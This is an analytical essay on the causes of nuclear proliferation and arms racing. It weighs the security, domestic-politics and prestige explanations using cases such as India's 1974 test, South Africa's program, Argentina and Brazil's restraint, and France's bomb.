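# Domestic interests and prestige in the nuclear arms race

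## What is the security explanation, and how could it be tested?

The nuclear arms race was the competition between the United States and the Soviet Union to build more and better nuclear weapons, from the 1940s until the end of the Cold War. Britain, France, China, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea also built arsenals. South Africa made six bombs and then dismantled them.

The usual explanation is fear of other states. The political scientist Scott Sagan called this the security model in *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* (1996). In this model, a state seeks nuclear weapons when it faces a serious military threat that it cannot meet in any other way, and goes without them otherwise. Sagan compared it with two rival models, one that traces weapons programs to domestic interests and one that traces them to prestige and identity.

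The security model has to explain both proliferation and arms racing, which writers often conflate. Proliferation is the acquisition of nuclear weapons by states that did not have them. Arms racing is competition among nuclear states to enlarge or improve their arsenals. A government without a bomb faces something close to a yes-or-no choice, and it may believe that the country's survival depends on that choice. A government with a thousand missiles is choosing whether to buy two hundred more, or a more accurate type, or submarines instead of bombers. Fear could settle the first choice without settling the second. Realists, who explain state behaviour by power and threat, concede roughly this much. In Sagan's account of their view, bureaucratic battles may well decide whether a state builds 500 or 1,000 intercontinental missiles, but nearly everyone in a government will soon agree that it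 needs a bomb once an enemy has one.

### The first bomb: a chain reaction

The security explanation starts from neorealism, the theory that states have no authority above them and so must each protect themselves. Nuclear weapons are so destructive that a state whose rival acquires them has to find a deterrent. A strong state can build its own, while a weak one can rely on an ally's promise to retaliate on its behalf, though that promise becomes less credible once keeping it would expose the ally's own cities to nuclear attack. "Proliferation begets proliferation," as George Shultz, US secretary of state under Ronald Reagan, put it, because each state that acquires nuclear weapons alarms others.

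The security explanation describes the spread of nuclear weapons as a chain of responses to threats. During the Second World War no government knew for certain that a bomb was possible, but each knew that others might be working on one. The United States built one first because it invested more and made better technical choices. Hiroshima proved that the weapon worked. In August 1945 Joseph Stalin reportedly told Igor Kurchatov, the head scientist of the Soviet program, that "the balance has been destroyed" and that a Soviet bomb would remove a great danger. Britain and France faced the Soviet army in Europe and came to doubt that Washington would risk its own cities for theirs. This doubt fits France better than Britain, which, as Sagan points out, had its bomb in 1952, before the Soviet Union had a secure means of striking back at the United States. China had faced American nuclear threats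 at the end of the Korean War and again in the Taiwan Straits crises of the mid-1950s, and its Soviet ally was unreliable. It tested a bomb in 1964. India, which had fought a war with China in 1962, set off what it called a "peaceful nuclear explosion" in May 1974. Pakistan then had a hostile neighbour with a nuclear device and a stronger army.

The model also explains restraint, since a state has less need for nuclear weapons when the threats it faces diminish. When President F. W. de Klerk told South Africa's parliament in March 1993 why the country had given up its bombs, he cited a ceasefire in Angola, independence for Namibia and the end of the Cold War. The model explains treaties too. Each state would most like to be the only nuclear power in its region, but its neighbours would not allow that to last, so it will abstain if they do. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 gives each state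 some confidence that the others are abstaining, and some warning if they stop. A member can leave on three months' notice by invoking its "supreme national interest". The model treats defection, which means breaking, leaving or refusing an agreement of mutual restraint to gain from what it forbids, as a response to danger.

The security explanation is strong. Sagan grants that it best explains the largest number of decisions to build nuclear weapons, including those of the United States, the Soviet Union, China, Israel and Pakistan, but he disputes that it explains them all.

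### More bombs: action and reaction

For states that already have arsenals, the security explanation is that each side builds in response to what the other builds or seems likely to build, a pattern called action-reaction. Robert McNamara, then US secretary of defense, gave the best-known statement of it in a speech on 18 September 1967, arguing that this happens whatever either side intends. The arms control analyst Michael Krepon quotes the speech in *Action, Reaction* (Arms Control Wonk, 2014).

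Political scientists call the mechanism behind this the security dilemma. A step that one state takes to protect itself makes its rivals less safe, because they can count its missiles but cannot be sure of its purposes. They arm in turn, and the first state ends up no safer than before. This can happen even if no state is aggressive. Elsewhere in his speech *Mutual Deterrence*, McNamara (1967) described the planning rule that keeps the process going. The United States had to assume the "worst plausible case" and be able to absorb a full Soviet attack with enough left to destroy the attacker. If both governments plan like that, the weapons each builds as insurance threaten the other.

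The rule may not fully explain the size of the US force. McNamara said that US alert forces carried more than 2,200 weapons, and that 400 of them delivered on the Soviet Union would destroy over a third of its population and half its industry. Worst-case planning requires some of that margin of more than five to one, since a first strike would destroy part of the force on the ground. It is harder to say how much of the rest was honest caution. In December 1962 McNamara had privately advised President Kennedy to take the estimated requirement for strategic forces and buy twice as much, which looks like security reasoning heavily biased toward a larger force. According to Arms Control Wonk, his inability to hold down what the Army, Navy and Air Force said they needed later helped to wear him out.

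The 1967 speech also contains a second mechanism, which people quote less often. McNamara spoke of a "mad momentum" in nuclear weaponry. Once a weapon works, he said, pressure comes from many directions to buy far more of it than prudence requires. That pressure comes from inside the country. In the same speech he endorsed a limited missile defence, the sort of system his own argument counted against.

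The strategist Albert Wohlstetter, who thought that the United States was competing too little, dismissed the action-reaction theory as a "portentous tautology". He had a point, because if potential moves count as well as real ones, almost any new weapon is a reaction to something. Harold Brown, secretary of defense under Jimmy Carter, observed that the Soviets built up both when the United States built up and when it slowed down. If so, American moves did not determine how fast the Soviets built from year to year. But a state trying to catch up would have behaved the same way.

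### Who gains inside the state

Five kinds of domestic actor recur in the record. The military services compete with one another for missions and budgets, and a new weapon can bring both. The weapons laboratories depend on a flow of new designs and, for decades, depended on explosions to test them. In the United States, these laboratories are the design centres at Los Alamos and Livermore, and Sandia, which engineers the non-nuclear parts. Contractors build the missiles, aircraft and submarines, and need new orders as old production lines run down. Legislators answer to the districts where the plants, bases and laboratories stand. Leaders want votes, and sometimes a triumph to distract from their troubles. The organisations among these actors each have an organisational stake, meaning the budget, jobs, careers and influence they would lose under arms restraint.

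Agreements to stop nuclear tests have left some of the best evidence about these people, because a proposed ban forces every agency to declare what it stands to lose. The main steps are these:

- **1958–1961.** The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing while they negotiated over a complete ban. At the end of August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume, and it carried out 30 atmospheric tests within 60 days. Kennedy ordered American tests at once. The first were small and underground, and the National Academies' *Nuclear Test Bans*, a history written in the 1980s, describes them as essentially a political reaction.
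- **1963.** The Limited Test Ban Treaty prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Underground tests remained legal as long as the radioactive debris stayed inside the testing country.
- **1974.** The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, between Washington and Moscow only, capped underground weapon tests at 150 kilotons, about ten times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. It entered into force only in 1990. The high ceiling bypassed the objections of the military and the laboratories to a full ban. The National Academies history adds that Richard Nixon, with the Watergate scandal closing in, wanted to show that he was still in command of foreign policy. Domestic interests can push towards an agreement as well as away from one.
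- **1996.** The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty prohibited all nuclear explosions. The UN General Assembly adopted it on 10 September, after the negotiators in Geneva had failed to reach unanimity, as IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026) recounts.

The 1996 test ban treaty is still not in force. It needs ratification by 44 named states that had nuclear technology when the talks took place, and nine are missing. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified; India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed; and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. The US Senate voted the treaty down in 1999. Support elsewhere is close to universal, with 188 signatories and 179 ratifications according to CTBTO's *Tonga ratifies CTBT completing treaty universalisation* (2026). In the meantime, voluntary moratoria restrain testing by the major nuclear powers. Chatham House's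 *Russia and the US put nuclear testing back on the table* (2025) notes that these have no legal force, but they have mostly held. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) counts more than 2,000 nuclear explosions since 1945, with fewer than 12 in the past three decades.

The moratoria came under strain in late 2025, when President Donald Trump accused Russia and China of secret tests, which both deny, and said he had told the Defense Department to start testing "on an equal basis". Russia's deputy foreign minister answered that Moscow would test only if Washington did first, according to AP's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026). On 5 November the Russian defence minister, Andrei Belousov, proposed preparing a test site in the Arctic and called this a necessary response to the American statements,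 as Mediazona's *Strategic bureaucratese* (2025) reported. Each government thus described its own plans as a reaction to the other's. But there were other possible reasons to test. In 2020, officials of the first Trump administration had debated a test as a way to gain leverage in arms control talks, according to Deep Cuts' *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2026).

### Two complaints about the evidence

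Sagan's first complaint is that the realist history relies heavily on statements such as these, in which decision-makers describe their own motives. They have every reason to say that they served the national interest, and little reason to admit that they approved a bomb to win an election. Stalin's remark to Kurchatov and de Klerk's speech to parliament may both be true, but we would expect both leaders to have said the same things even if their motives had been different.

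He also objects to how scholars match nuclear decisions to threats by date. They observe a decision to build, look back for a threat that "must" have caused it, and usually find one, since few states have ever gone ten years without a plausible danger. They explain decisions to abstain by looking for a threat that went away. India's test came ten years after China's, yet realists still link the two by attributing the gap to the time that research and development took. They would also have counted a three-year gap as confirmation.

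Better archives would help test the security explanation only up to a point, because officials with private interests also cite foreign threats. An air force general who wants a new bomber will point to Soviet air defences rather than his service's budget, and he probably believes what he says, having spent a career thinking about them. A laboratory director who warns that untested warheads will become unreliable has a stake in testing but is also among the few people competent to judge. In the domestic account, such officials exaggerate foreign dangers to get what they want, and Sagan describes threats in that account as "windows of opportunity" for parochial interests. In the security account, they are reporting the dangers, so both accounts predict that the archives will contain many alarming memoranda.

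The domestic explanation has the same problem. Every weapon has a manufacturer and a service that operates it, so somebody gains from every program, including those the country badly needed. Finding a beneficiary therefore does little to show that domestic interests drove the program.

### Five tests

Evidence about conduct can distinguish the two accounts where their predictions differ. Five questions are the most useful for this, but none is decisive alone.

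1. Did the push for the weapon come before the threat? Defenders of the security model often explain the French bomb by the Suez crisis of 1956, when American and Soviet pressure forced France to withdraw its troops from Egypt. Sagan dates the two decisions that launched the program to December 1954 and May 1955. That rules out Suez as the origin. It does not rule out the Soviet army, which was there all along.
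2. Whom did the leaders consult? A government that wants a weapon for defence would normally ask its defence ministry and its generals how they would use it. India's defence minister reportedly learned of the 1974 test only about ten days beforehand, and nobody asked his opinion. Secrecy can shrink the circle even when the fear is real, so the question is who was missing from it and who was present.
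3. Does the weapon fit the threat? Officials who mean to deter a particular enemy need something that their forces can deliver. South Africa's first device was too large for an aircraft to carry. First devices tend to be crude everywhere, though, and a bad fit means more if it persists.
4. Did equally threatened states choose alike? West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland were all capable of building a bomb and all faced the same Soviet Union as France, and none of them built one. The weak point is the word "equally", since nobody can measure threat that finely, and allies and past wars differ from case to case.
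5. Did an organisation change its position when its stake changed and the threat did not? This comes closest to an experiment, because the foreign danger stays constant. In 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, were uncertain about the limited test ban until the Kennedy administration agreed to four safeguards that they had proposed. Two of these, a continuing program of underground tests and support for the weapons laboratories, protected budgets and work. But the other two, readiness to resume atmospheric tests and better detection of Soviet ones, dealt with the risk that Moscow would cheat, and chiefs who cared about nothing except security could have asked for all four. A cleaner case would be one in which the organisation gains money or work and the country gains no extra protection.

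## What did domestic politics contribute to decisions to build or abandon the bomb?

The decision to build a first bomb should be the hardest to explain by domestic politics, because realists expect fear to make nearly everyone in a government agree on it. The domestic explanation is strongest for India and South Africa, where nuclear scientists were working on explosives before their governments had decided what the explosives were for. Foreign dangers mattered there too, and later research has given them more weight in India's decision. Argentina and Brazil are the usual examples of domestic politics encouraging restraint.

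### How a program finds supporters

The domestic politics model explains nuclear weapons programs by how they serve organisations, officials and politicians inside the state, whether or not they also serve the country. Sagan found three kinds of actor recurring in the case studies: the nuclear energy establishment (the officials who run state laboratories and civilian reactors); military groups, often in the air force but sometimes naval officers interested in nuclear propulsion; and politicians in countries where a party or the public strongly wants the bomb.

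In the process he describes, scientists in a state laboratory first propose a weapon because the work is technically exciting and keeps money and prestige coming in. They then find, or sometimes create, a sponsor in the armed forces, typically among officers whose duties the weapon would suit. Together, the scientists and officers win over ministers and legislators by shaping their beliefs about the foreign threat and the cost, which they can do because they supply much of the information. In this model, the weapons program comes first, and its supporters then look for a problem that would justify it.

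Sagan borrowed this sequence from studies of how the United States and the Soviet Union bought weapons during the Cold War, and he admits that nobody has a well-developed theory of when such coalitions form or when they win. He cites an estimate that about thirty countries in the mid-1990s had the industry and expertise to build a bomb in a crash program. Most of them presumably had ambitious nuclear scientists too, but only a handful had built one. The model can describe in hindsight how a coalition prevailed, but it cannot predict which coalitions will.

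### India: ten years after China's test

Sagan thinks India fits the model best. He argues that if the Chinese test of 1964 had convinced officials in New Delhi that they needed a deterrent, they would have rushed to build one or sought protection from a nuclear power. They did neither consistently. American intelligence agencies had estimated in 1963 that India could test a weapon in four or five years, but there is no evidence of a crash program. Indian officials also rejected bilateral guarantees as incompatible with non-alignment, refused to consider foreign bases, and publicly questioned whether any guarantee would be credible.

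A long argument inside the Indian government followed the Chinese test. Prime Minister Lal Bahadur Shastri opposed an arsenal, partly because he thought the estimated cost of $42–84 million was too high. Homi Bhabha, the head of the Atomic Energy Commission, lobbied loudly for a weapons capability. He claimed that India could have a bomb in 18 months and 50 bombs for less than $21 million, a figure that left out the reactors, the plutonium separation plants and the cost of taking scientists away from development projects. He said six months would be enough with an American blueprint, according to the historian George Perkovich, quoted by the Nuclear Museum.

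Shastri rebuked legislators who repeated Bhabha's cost figures. But he compromised with the commission and the pro-bomb wing of his Congress party by agreeing to a secret project that would put scientists within six months of a "peaceful" nuclear explosion. Raja Ramanna, the physicist who directed the project, later wrote that getting Shastri's consent "must have required great persuasion".

Both men died in January 1966. Bhabha's successor, Vikram Sarabhai, opposed nuclear explosives of every kind and ordered a halt to the preparations. This partly supports the domestic explanation, since policy changed with the official while the Chinese threat remained. But Sarabhai ran the same organisation as Bhabha, with the same budget and careers at stake, and took the opposite view, so knowing which agency an official leads is not always enough to predict what they will want.

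In Sagan's account, the pro-bomb scientists took their case to Prime Minister Indira Gandhi after Sarabhai's death in 1971. They also allied themselves with the defence laboratories, whose help they needed to make explosive lenses, the shaped charges that compress a bomb's core. Their sponsor was therefore another group of scientists rather than the military, and nobody asked the armed services how nuclear weapons would affect their war plans. The foreign minister learned of the May 1974 test only 48 hours beforehand, later than the defence minister. K. B. Lall, a former defence secretary, remarked that "if it was a defense project, there should have been some discussion". No systematic program of weapons or further tests followed, and the government was unprepared when Canada cut off its nuclear assistance.

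Gandhi also had a political reason to approve the test. Support for her government had reached a record low in late 1973 and early 1974, after a recession, large riots and a split in her party. The test took place during a crackdown on striking railway workers. In a June poll, 91 percent of literate adults knew of the test, and 90 percent of those said they were personally proud of it. Gandhi's support rose by a third within a month. The Indian Institute of Public Opinion, which ran the polls, attributed the rise to both the test and her firmness towards the strikers, and Sagan thinks the test contributed more. The rise is weak evidence that she approved the test to gain support. Gandhi denied that domestic concerns had influenced her, though she acknowledged that the test "would have been useful for elections".

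Perkovich's later work weakens the explanation based on Gandhi's unpopularity. In a passage quoted by the National Security Archive, a Washington institute that publishes declassified documents, he conjectures that her government supported a nuclear explosive in principle by late 1971. Scientists began concentrated work on the vital components in spring 1972, and in September 1972 she formally approved final preparations for a test. The crisis of 1973–74 therefore came too late to explain why India had a device, though her unpopularity could still explain why she gave the last go-ahead in early 1974.

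The earlier date also places the decision closer to foreign events. During India's 1971 war with Pakistan, the United States sent warships to the Bay of Bengal, which strengthened India's resolve, according to Business Standard's *Smiling Buddha to Operation Shakti*. Early in 1972 Pakistan's leader, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, decided to start a weapons program, and Gandhi received intelligence of his decision. The political scientist Jacques Hymans suggests that she may have wanted to show the great powers that India could play the same game, a motive closer to concern for standing than to fear of attack. The foreign consequences of testing probably looked mild as well. The Wilson Center's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* describes how Richard Nixon and Henry Kissinger placed little value on the Non-Proliferation Treaty and did not make India's nuclear intentions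 an issue.

None of this explains the timing that puzzled Sagan. India waited nearly ten years after China, its stronger rival, tested a bomb. It then tested its own less than three years after signing a friendship treaty with Moscow and defeating and breaking up Pakistan, its weaker rival.

Historians disagree about who restarted the work. The Nuclear Weapon Archive, a website on the history of nuclear weapons, gives two accounts, both of which have the work resuming while Sarabhai was still alive. Perkovich thinks the scientists acted on their own initiative. The journalist Raj Chengappa writes that Gandhi approved the effort at the urging of her secretary, P. N. Haksar, and told Sarabhai not to interfere. If Chengappa is right, the push came from the prime minister's office, so the first step in the sequence was not bottom-up. The website also mentions China's 1967 thermonuclear test and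 its troop movements into disputed areas, and says that India's slow accumulation of plutonium delayed the work.

InDepthNews' *Fifty Years On* gives a thinly documented account of the final meeting. Haksar and another adviser, P. N. Dhar, urged postponement. When the defence minister's scientific adviser began to go through the pros and cons, Gandhi interrupted and told Ramanna to proceed. She does not seem to have wanted a strategic assessment, but the project had been under way for about two years by then, and she may have felt she had already settled the matter.

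The Chinese bomb probably kept India debating whether to build its own, and without it Bhabha would have had a much weaker case when he lobbied for one. But the Chinese threat does not explain the pace of India's program. At most, the evidence supports the conclusion that India's leaders had a security reason to want the option of a bomb, and that scientists and their backers in the prime minister's office decided when to build a device.

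### South Africa: a mining project and a war next door

South Africa's program started with the mining industry. In 1969 the Atomic Energy Board, the state nuclear research body, set up a committee on using nuclear explosions for mining. According to *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* (Barletta and Ellington, 1999), in March 1971 the minister of mines, Carl de Wet, authorised research on a first device. In May 1974 a team fired a scale model without nuclear material, and later that year Prime Minister John Vorster approved the development of explosives and an underground test site in the Kalahari Desert.

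South Africa's nuclear explosives program was more than four years old when Cuban troops intervened in Angola in October 1975, so the intervention cannot explain why the program began. Sagan concludes that the nuclear power and mining industries championed the program because they wanted to use the explosives in mines and raise their standing in international science.

Defenders of the security model can accept all of these dates. For them, the important question is when South African leaders began to see the devices as weapons rather than mining tools, and the people best placed to know give different answers.

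| Who gives the date | When the aim became weapons | Cuban troops in Angola by then? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A US intelligence report of 1983 | 1973 | No |
| President F. W. de Klerk, and inspectors of the International Atomic Energy Agency | 1974 | No |
| Waldo Stumpf, head of the state Atomic Energy Corporation | 1977 | Yes |
| Officials of Armscor, the state arms company | October 1978 | Yes |

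If one of the two later dates is right, security explains the decision well. The project would then have turned from civilian to military after Soviet-backed Cuban troops had arrived in Angola, across the border from Namibia, which South Africa then controlled, and after the United States had stopped supplying fuel for South Africa's research reactor. The Cuban force eventually grew to 50,000, according to the Nuclear Museum. If one of the earlier dates is right, the war in Angola can at most have confirmed a decision that Vorster had already made. De Klerk claimed no more than that when he told parliament that the Cuban build-up had "reinforced the perception" that South Africa needed a deterrent.

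Stumpf's date deserves some caution, because his corporation absorbed the board that ran the project and he had a reason to describe its early years as peaceful. The American date comes from a partly censored report, so outsiders cannot judge the evidence for it.

The first device was too large for any aircraft to carry, but its size is a sign of how the program began and only weak evidence of what the program was for ten years later. Sagan reports that the device's designers did not consult the military or consider size and weight. Armscor, which took over production at the end of the 1970s, did design bombs for delivery. Barletta and Ellington's sources agree that South Africa had no deliverable weapon until 1982, and in 1987 Armscor completed its first fully qualified model, which a modified Buccaneer bomber could carry.

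South Africa's strategy also did not require a deliverable bomb at first. In April 1978 P. W. Botha, then defence minister, approved a plan in three phases. The government would at first neither confirm nor deny that it had a bomb. If South African territory came under threat, it would consider privately telling the United States and other powers about the bomb, in the hope that they would intervene. If they did not, it would consider a public demonstration, perhaps an underground test. A device too heavy for an aircraft to carry would have been adequate for that.

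Sagan finds the plan to test a bomb during a Soviet invasion so strange that he thinks it was invented afterwards to justify devices that scientists had built for other reasons. Such a test might have discouraged the Americans from intervening, and would have risked a Soviet nuclear strike. He may be right about the plan's origin, but desperate governments do adopt bad strategies, and Botha was planning for a state that expected no outside help.

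The end of the program is just as hard to interpret. De Klerk became president in September 1989 and immediately asked for a report on dismantling the bombs, two months before the Berlin Wall fell. Workers took the weapons apart before international inspectors could visit, and officials burned the policy and design records. Sagan infers that the government feared leaving a bomb to the African National Congress, which was likely to come to power, and perhaps also feared that white extremists would seize one. But de Klerk cited improved security, and part of that improvement, the 1988 agreement on Namibia's independence, came before his request. He also chose the slower of two ways to dismantle the arsenal, one complete weapon at a time, which left South Africa with a working deterrent until the last one was gone. He would have had less reason to do that if he had been worried only about his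 successors.

De Klerk had a different motive, according to Barletta and Ellington. He wanted to end South Africa's international isolation, and in September 1989 he told his senior advisers that this required dismantling both apartheid and the nuclear program.

### Argentina and Brazil: the politics of trade

In *The Political Economy of Nuclear Restraint*, the political scientist Etel Solingen (1994) had already argued more generally that a government's nuclear policy depends on which economic coalition keeps it in power. Coalitions that want foreign trade and investment draw support from banks, exporting firms and finance ministries, while their opponents rely on firms that compete with imports, state employees, unskilled workers and sometimes the armed forces. She limited her argument to what she called "fence-sitters", countries outside the original five nuclear powers that had not committed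 themselves either way, and she did not dismiss security as a factor for them.

In her account, trade coalitions favour nuclear restraint for two reasons. Since the 1970s, countries that refused international nuclear inspection have lost access to technology, capital and markets. A nuclear program is also expensive, and it sustains the state companies and military bureaucracies that economic reformers want to shrink. A reforming politician who gives up the program therefore gains foreign approval and weakens domestic rivals. She stressed that such politicians see little value in nuclear ambiguity to begin with, so they are not simply giving up the right to a bomb in exchange for benefits.

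In the early 1950s Argentina and Brazil both had nationalist presidents who distrusted foreign capital and pursued nuclear independence. Juan Perón announced that Argentina had mastered nuclear fusion, relying on a false claim by Ronald Richter, the Austrian physicist who ran the program. Getúlio Vargas demanded nuclear know-how from the United States in exchange for uranium and thorium, and in 1954 the head of Brazil's research council tried to buy enrichment centrifuges from West Germany. Vargas's successor, who wanted foreign investment, dismissed that official the same year and gave the Americans a two-year monopoly on uranium research and extraction, although the threat from Argentina had not changed.

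Coalitions that supported nuclear programs did not always prevail. The Argentine navy protected the country's program for 35 years after Perón's fall in 1955, including from an economy minister who attacked its cost in the late 1970s. The decisive change came when Carlos Menem in Argentina and Fernando Collor in Brazil staked their presidencies on opening their economies. The two governments jointly renounced nuclear weapons in November 1990 and had approved a system of mutual inspection by December 1991.

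Peace between Argentina and Brazil does not explain why they changed course. They had not fought each other since 1828, so a realist would say they had no need of the bomb, but that was equally true during the two decades in which both kept their options open. Sagan adds that Argentina's defeat by nuclear-armed Britain in the 1982 Falklands war should have made its leaders keener on nuclear weapons. Protection by an ally does not explain the change either. In *Author's Response*, her reply to reviewers of her later book *Nuclear Logics*, Solingen pointed out that Argentina, Brazil and South Africa all reversed course without a superpower's guarantee.

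The chronology is a more serious objection to her argument. Two military dictators, General Videla of Argentina and General Figueiredo of Brazil, signed the first nuclear cooperation agreements in 1980, a decade before Menem and Collor. Technical experts had been cooperating increasingly since the mid-1970s, according to *Rethinking Nuclear Cooperation in Argentina’s and Brazil’s Competition for Prestige, 1972–1980*. The Wilson Center's *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation* gives much of the credit for averting a race to Presidents José Sarney and Raúl Alfonsín, who decided in the 1980s to trust each other. Neither was an orthodox economic liberal, and Brazil suspended payments on its foreign debt under Sarney in 1987.

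Solingen replies that the dictators were not economic nationalists of the old kind. Bankers, industrialists and technocrats largely ran their economic policy, which relied on foreign investment, industrial exports and foreign loans, so the dictators had good reason to avoid penalties over their nuclear programs. Their nuclear policy was similarly mixed. Both countries rejected the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but neither built nor threatened to build a weapon. She also describes Sarney and Alfonsín as moving at a moderate pace on both economic reform and nuclear cooperation.

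The reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to refute. If partly open economies go with partly restrained nuclear policies, only a very clear case can count against the theory, and most governments are not clear cases. Solingen claims "no more than a probabilistic relationship".

Argentina and Brazil may also have had little to give up. The University of Birmingham's *Workshop on The Origins of Argentina Brazil Nuclear Cooperation* (2012), which drew on former officials and documents, concludes that their political rivalry never became a nuclear one. Americas Quarterly (2015) reports that neither country was close to a full weapons program and that both worried more about American restrictions on technology than about each other's nuclear work.

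Solingen found that parts of the Brazilian military ran a "parallel program" with weapons applications in the 1980s. But the officers who favoured weapons never gained political traction, according to Spektor (2015), in *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation between Brazil and Argentina*. Control of Brazil's nuclear program went to the navy, which wanted reactors for submarines and argued against building a bomb. If Spektor is right, the trade coalitions explain why Menem and Collor accepted inspectors better than they explain why neither country had a weapon. Sagan lists navies interested in nuclear propulsion among the groups likely to push for the bomb, but the Brazilian navy's organisational stake led it to oppose one.

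## Did states want nuclear weapons for prestige?

If Indira Gandhi tested a nuclear device in 1974 to show the great powers that India could do what they did, her motive was closer to what writers usually call prestige than to fear of attack or an agency's interests. But writers use "prestige" to mean several different things.

Prestige can be a means to influence. A government may expect a bomb to get it a hearing in Washington or a seat at disarmament talks, and it may want that influence for ordinary reasons, including defence. Prestige can also be the goal, as when a leader feels the country would not be itself without the bomb, regardless of what the bomb achieves. The norms model is broader than either idea, and explains nuclear decisions by shared beliefs about what a proper modern state should have or refuse.

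Realists can accept prestige as a means to influence, because they can count influence as a diffuse kind of security. Sagan complains that most case studies also treat prestige this way, mentioning that a bomb would bring it without explaining why, or why the same act brings credit in one decade and disgrace in another.

### Airlines, flags and bombs

Sagan took his answer from sociologists who argue that much of the resemblance between organisations in different countries comes from imitation. Air Malawi, Royal Nepal Airlines and Air Myanmar existed because their governments believed that a modern state has a national airline, not because they were a cheap way to move people or because a lobby had demanded them. Very poor countries with few scientists set up official science boards for the same reason. In this view, advanced weapons are partly national symbols, like flags and Olympic teams.

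Political scientists argue that norms spread through power as well as example. Religious campaigners opposed the slave trade, but it took the British navy to suppress it at sea. The strongest states likewise backed the Non-Proliferation Treaty because it suited them, but it then constrained them too. In Sagan's account, the treaty changed how governments gained prestige, from joining the nuclear club in the 1960s to being members of the treaty by the 1990s.

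One weakness of the airline comparison is that dozens of poor countries founded airlines, but only five states had tested a bomb when the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968. Cost explains part of the difference, though Sweden and West Germany could have afforded a bomb. If governments had believed that every modern state needed one, more of the rich ones would have built it. They must have believed only that great powers have nuclear weapons, and few considered their own countries great powers.

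Barry O'Neill's *Nuclear Weapons and National Prestige* (2006) gives a more exact account of why the bomb in particular should impress anyone. He set out the idea briefly in the Institute for Advanced Study's *Nuclear Weapons and Clear Lines*, in which he distinguishes quality, reputation and prestige. A state has a quality if it really is accomplished, a reputation if other governments think it is, and prestige, roughly, if each of those governments thinks the others think so.

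Beliefs about what others believe matter when governments are choosing sides. Suppose two states compete to lead a region, and the smaller countries mostly want to join whichever side attracts the most support. A small country's own opinion of the rivals is then less useful to it than a good guess about the other countries' opinions. A rival with prestige therefore has an advantage even over one that is privately just as well regarded.

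People find it hard to judge what others believe without a public event. Countries become more literate or democratic gradually, and observers disagree about how far they have progressed. A nuclear explosion either happens or does not, with no practical weapon in between, so everyone knows that everyone else has noticed. O'Neill searched databases of historical studies for other achievements that had brought countries prestige, and found aircraft carriers, supersonic airliners, space programs, and firsts such as the British expedition's ascent of Everest. Most had a similarly clear threshold. This suggests that a clear threshold helps an achievement bring prestige, but French literature and German universities seem to have brought prestige without one.

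O'Neill also points out that a state can sometimes show its ability better by holding back. That presumably works only for a country whose ability nobody doubts.

### France before and after de Gaulle

France is the main case for the norms model, and its program was under way before the Suez crisis. Prime Minister Pierre Mendès France started secret weapons research in December 1954, and on 28 December the government created an office under General Albert Buchalet to run it, according to the Indian Defence Review. The defence ministry provided money for a prototype in May 1955. Sagan adds that Suez would have been a poor reason to want a bomb, since Britain had one and also had to withdraw from Egypt.

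One explanation for France's nuclear program is the country's loss of rank. France ended the Second World War on the winning side, but others had liberated it, and it was losing its empire. The stated purpose of its first five-year plan for atomic energy, in 1951, was to ensure that France would "still be an important country" ten years later.

Charles de Gaulle spoke about the bomb in much the same way. When a strategist sent him a book on French nuclear doctrine, he replied that for him the only important question was "Will France remain France?" He told President Eisenhower in 1959 that a France without world responsibility "would be unworthy of herself", and that France would arm itself with atomic weapons for this reason. But he also asked Eisenhower that year whether future presidents would risk American cities to keep Berlin, Brussels and Paris free. He gave Eisenhower both explanations,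 prestige and security, and there is no obvious reason to treat one as a cover for the other.

De Gaulle's words also cannot explain why the program began, because he returned to power only in June 1958. Prime Minister Félix Gaillard had decided in principle early that year to build and test a plutonium bomb in 1960, according to ICAAD's *The Major Decisions That Led to the French Nuclear Tests*. In July de Gaulle's government set the date for early 1960, and the test took place in the Sahara on 13 February. His idea of grandeur is better evidence about what France did with the bomb afterwards.

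Defenders of the security model can point to a threat that arose at the right time. On 30 December 1954, two days after Buchalet's office was created, the French parliament voted to ratify the Paris Agreements, which let West Germany into NATO (Office of the Historian). NATO was also turning to American tactical nuclear weapons to make up for its shortage of troops. According to a White House (1954) memorandum of 8 December, Eisenhower insisted that the United States must remain free to use atomic weapons on its own decision if American forces were to stay in Europe. French ministers presumably never saw that memorandum, but they knew that the decision would not be theirs. They had reason to fear living beside a rearmed Germany under the protection of weapons that another country controlled, and that prospect was also humiliating.

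The seven threatened European states that did not build a bomb are weaker evidence against the security model than they seem. West Germany had promised in the Paris Agreements not to make nuclear weapons on its territory, and Italy's peace treaty forbade them. Sweden and Switzerland both looked into building a bomb before deciding against it. Belgium, the Netherlands and Norway were small. France was the only one of the eight that was large, free to build a bomb and used to being a great power. Realists will emphasise its size and freedom to build, and believers in norms its great-power past, but one case cannot show which explanation is right.

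De Gaulle's later policy gives the norms model more support. He was confident that the Soviets would not attack NATO in both the Berlin crisis that began in 1958 and the Cuban crisis of 1962, though France had no working nuclear force in either. His followers declared that French weapons should point in all directions, which is strange if France wanted them because of the Soviet army. Sagan also counts France's doctrine of "proportional deterrence", a threat to do more limited damage than the Americans threatened, as a sign that deterring Moscow was only a justification. This is weaker evidence, because a small force can threaten only limited damage, and the doctrine, which CVCE describes as a strategy of "weak to strong", would also suit a middle-sized country that feared a Soviet attack.

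### The Union Jack on top of it

The best-known remark about prestige and the bomb is attributed to Ernest Bevin, Britain's foreign secretary after the war. At a secret committee of ministers in October 1946, he is supposed to have said that Britain needed a bomb with "the bloody Union Jack on top of it". The remark does not appear in the minutes. According to the British Academy's *The Nuclear Certificate*, Sir Michael Perrin, a scientific adviser who was present, recalled it in a BBC *Timewatch* programme in September 1982. Perrin may have misremembered it after 36 years, but official minute-takers would probably have left it out even if Bevin had said it.

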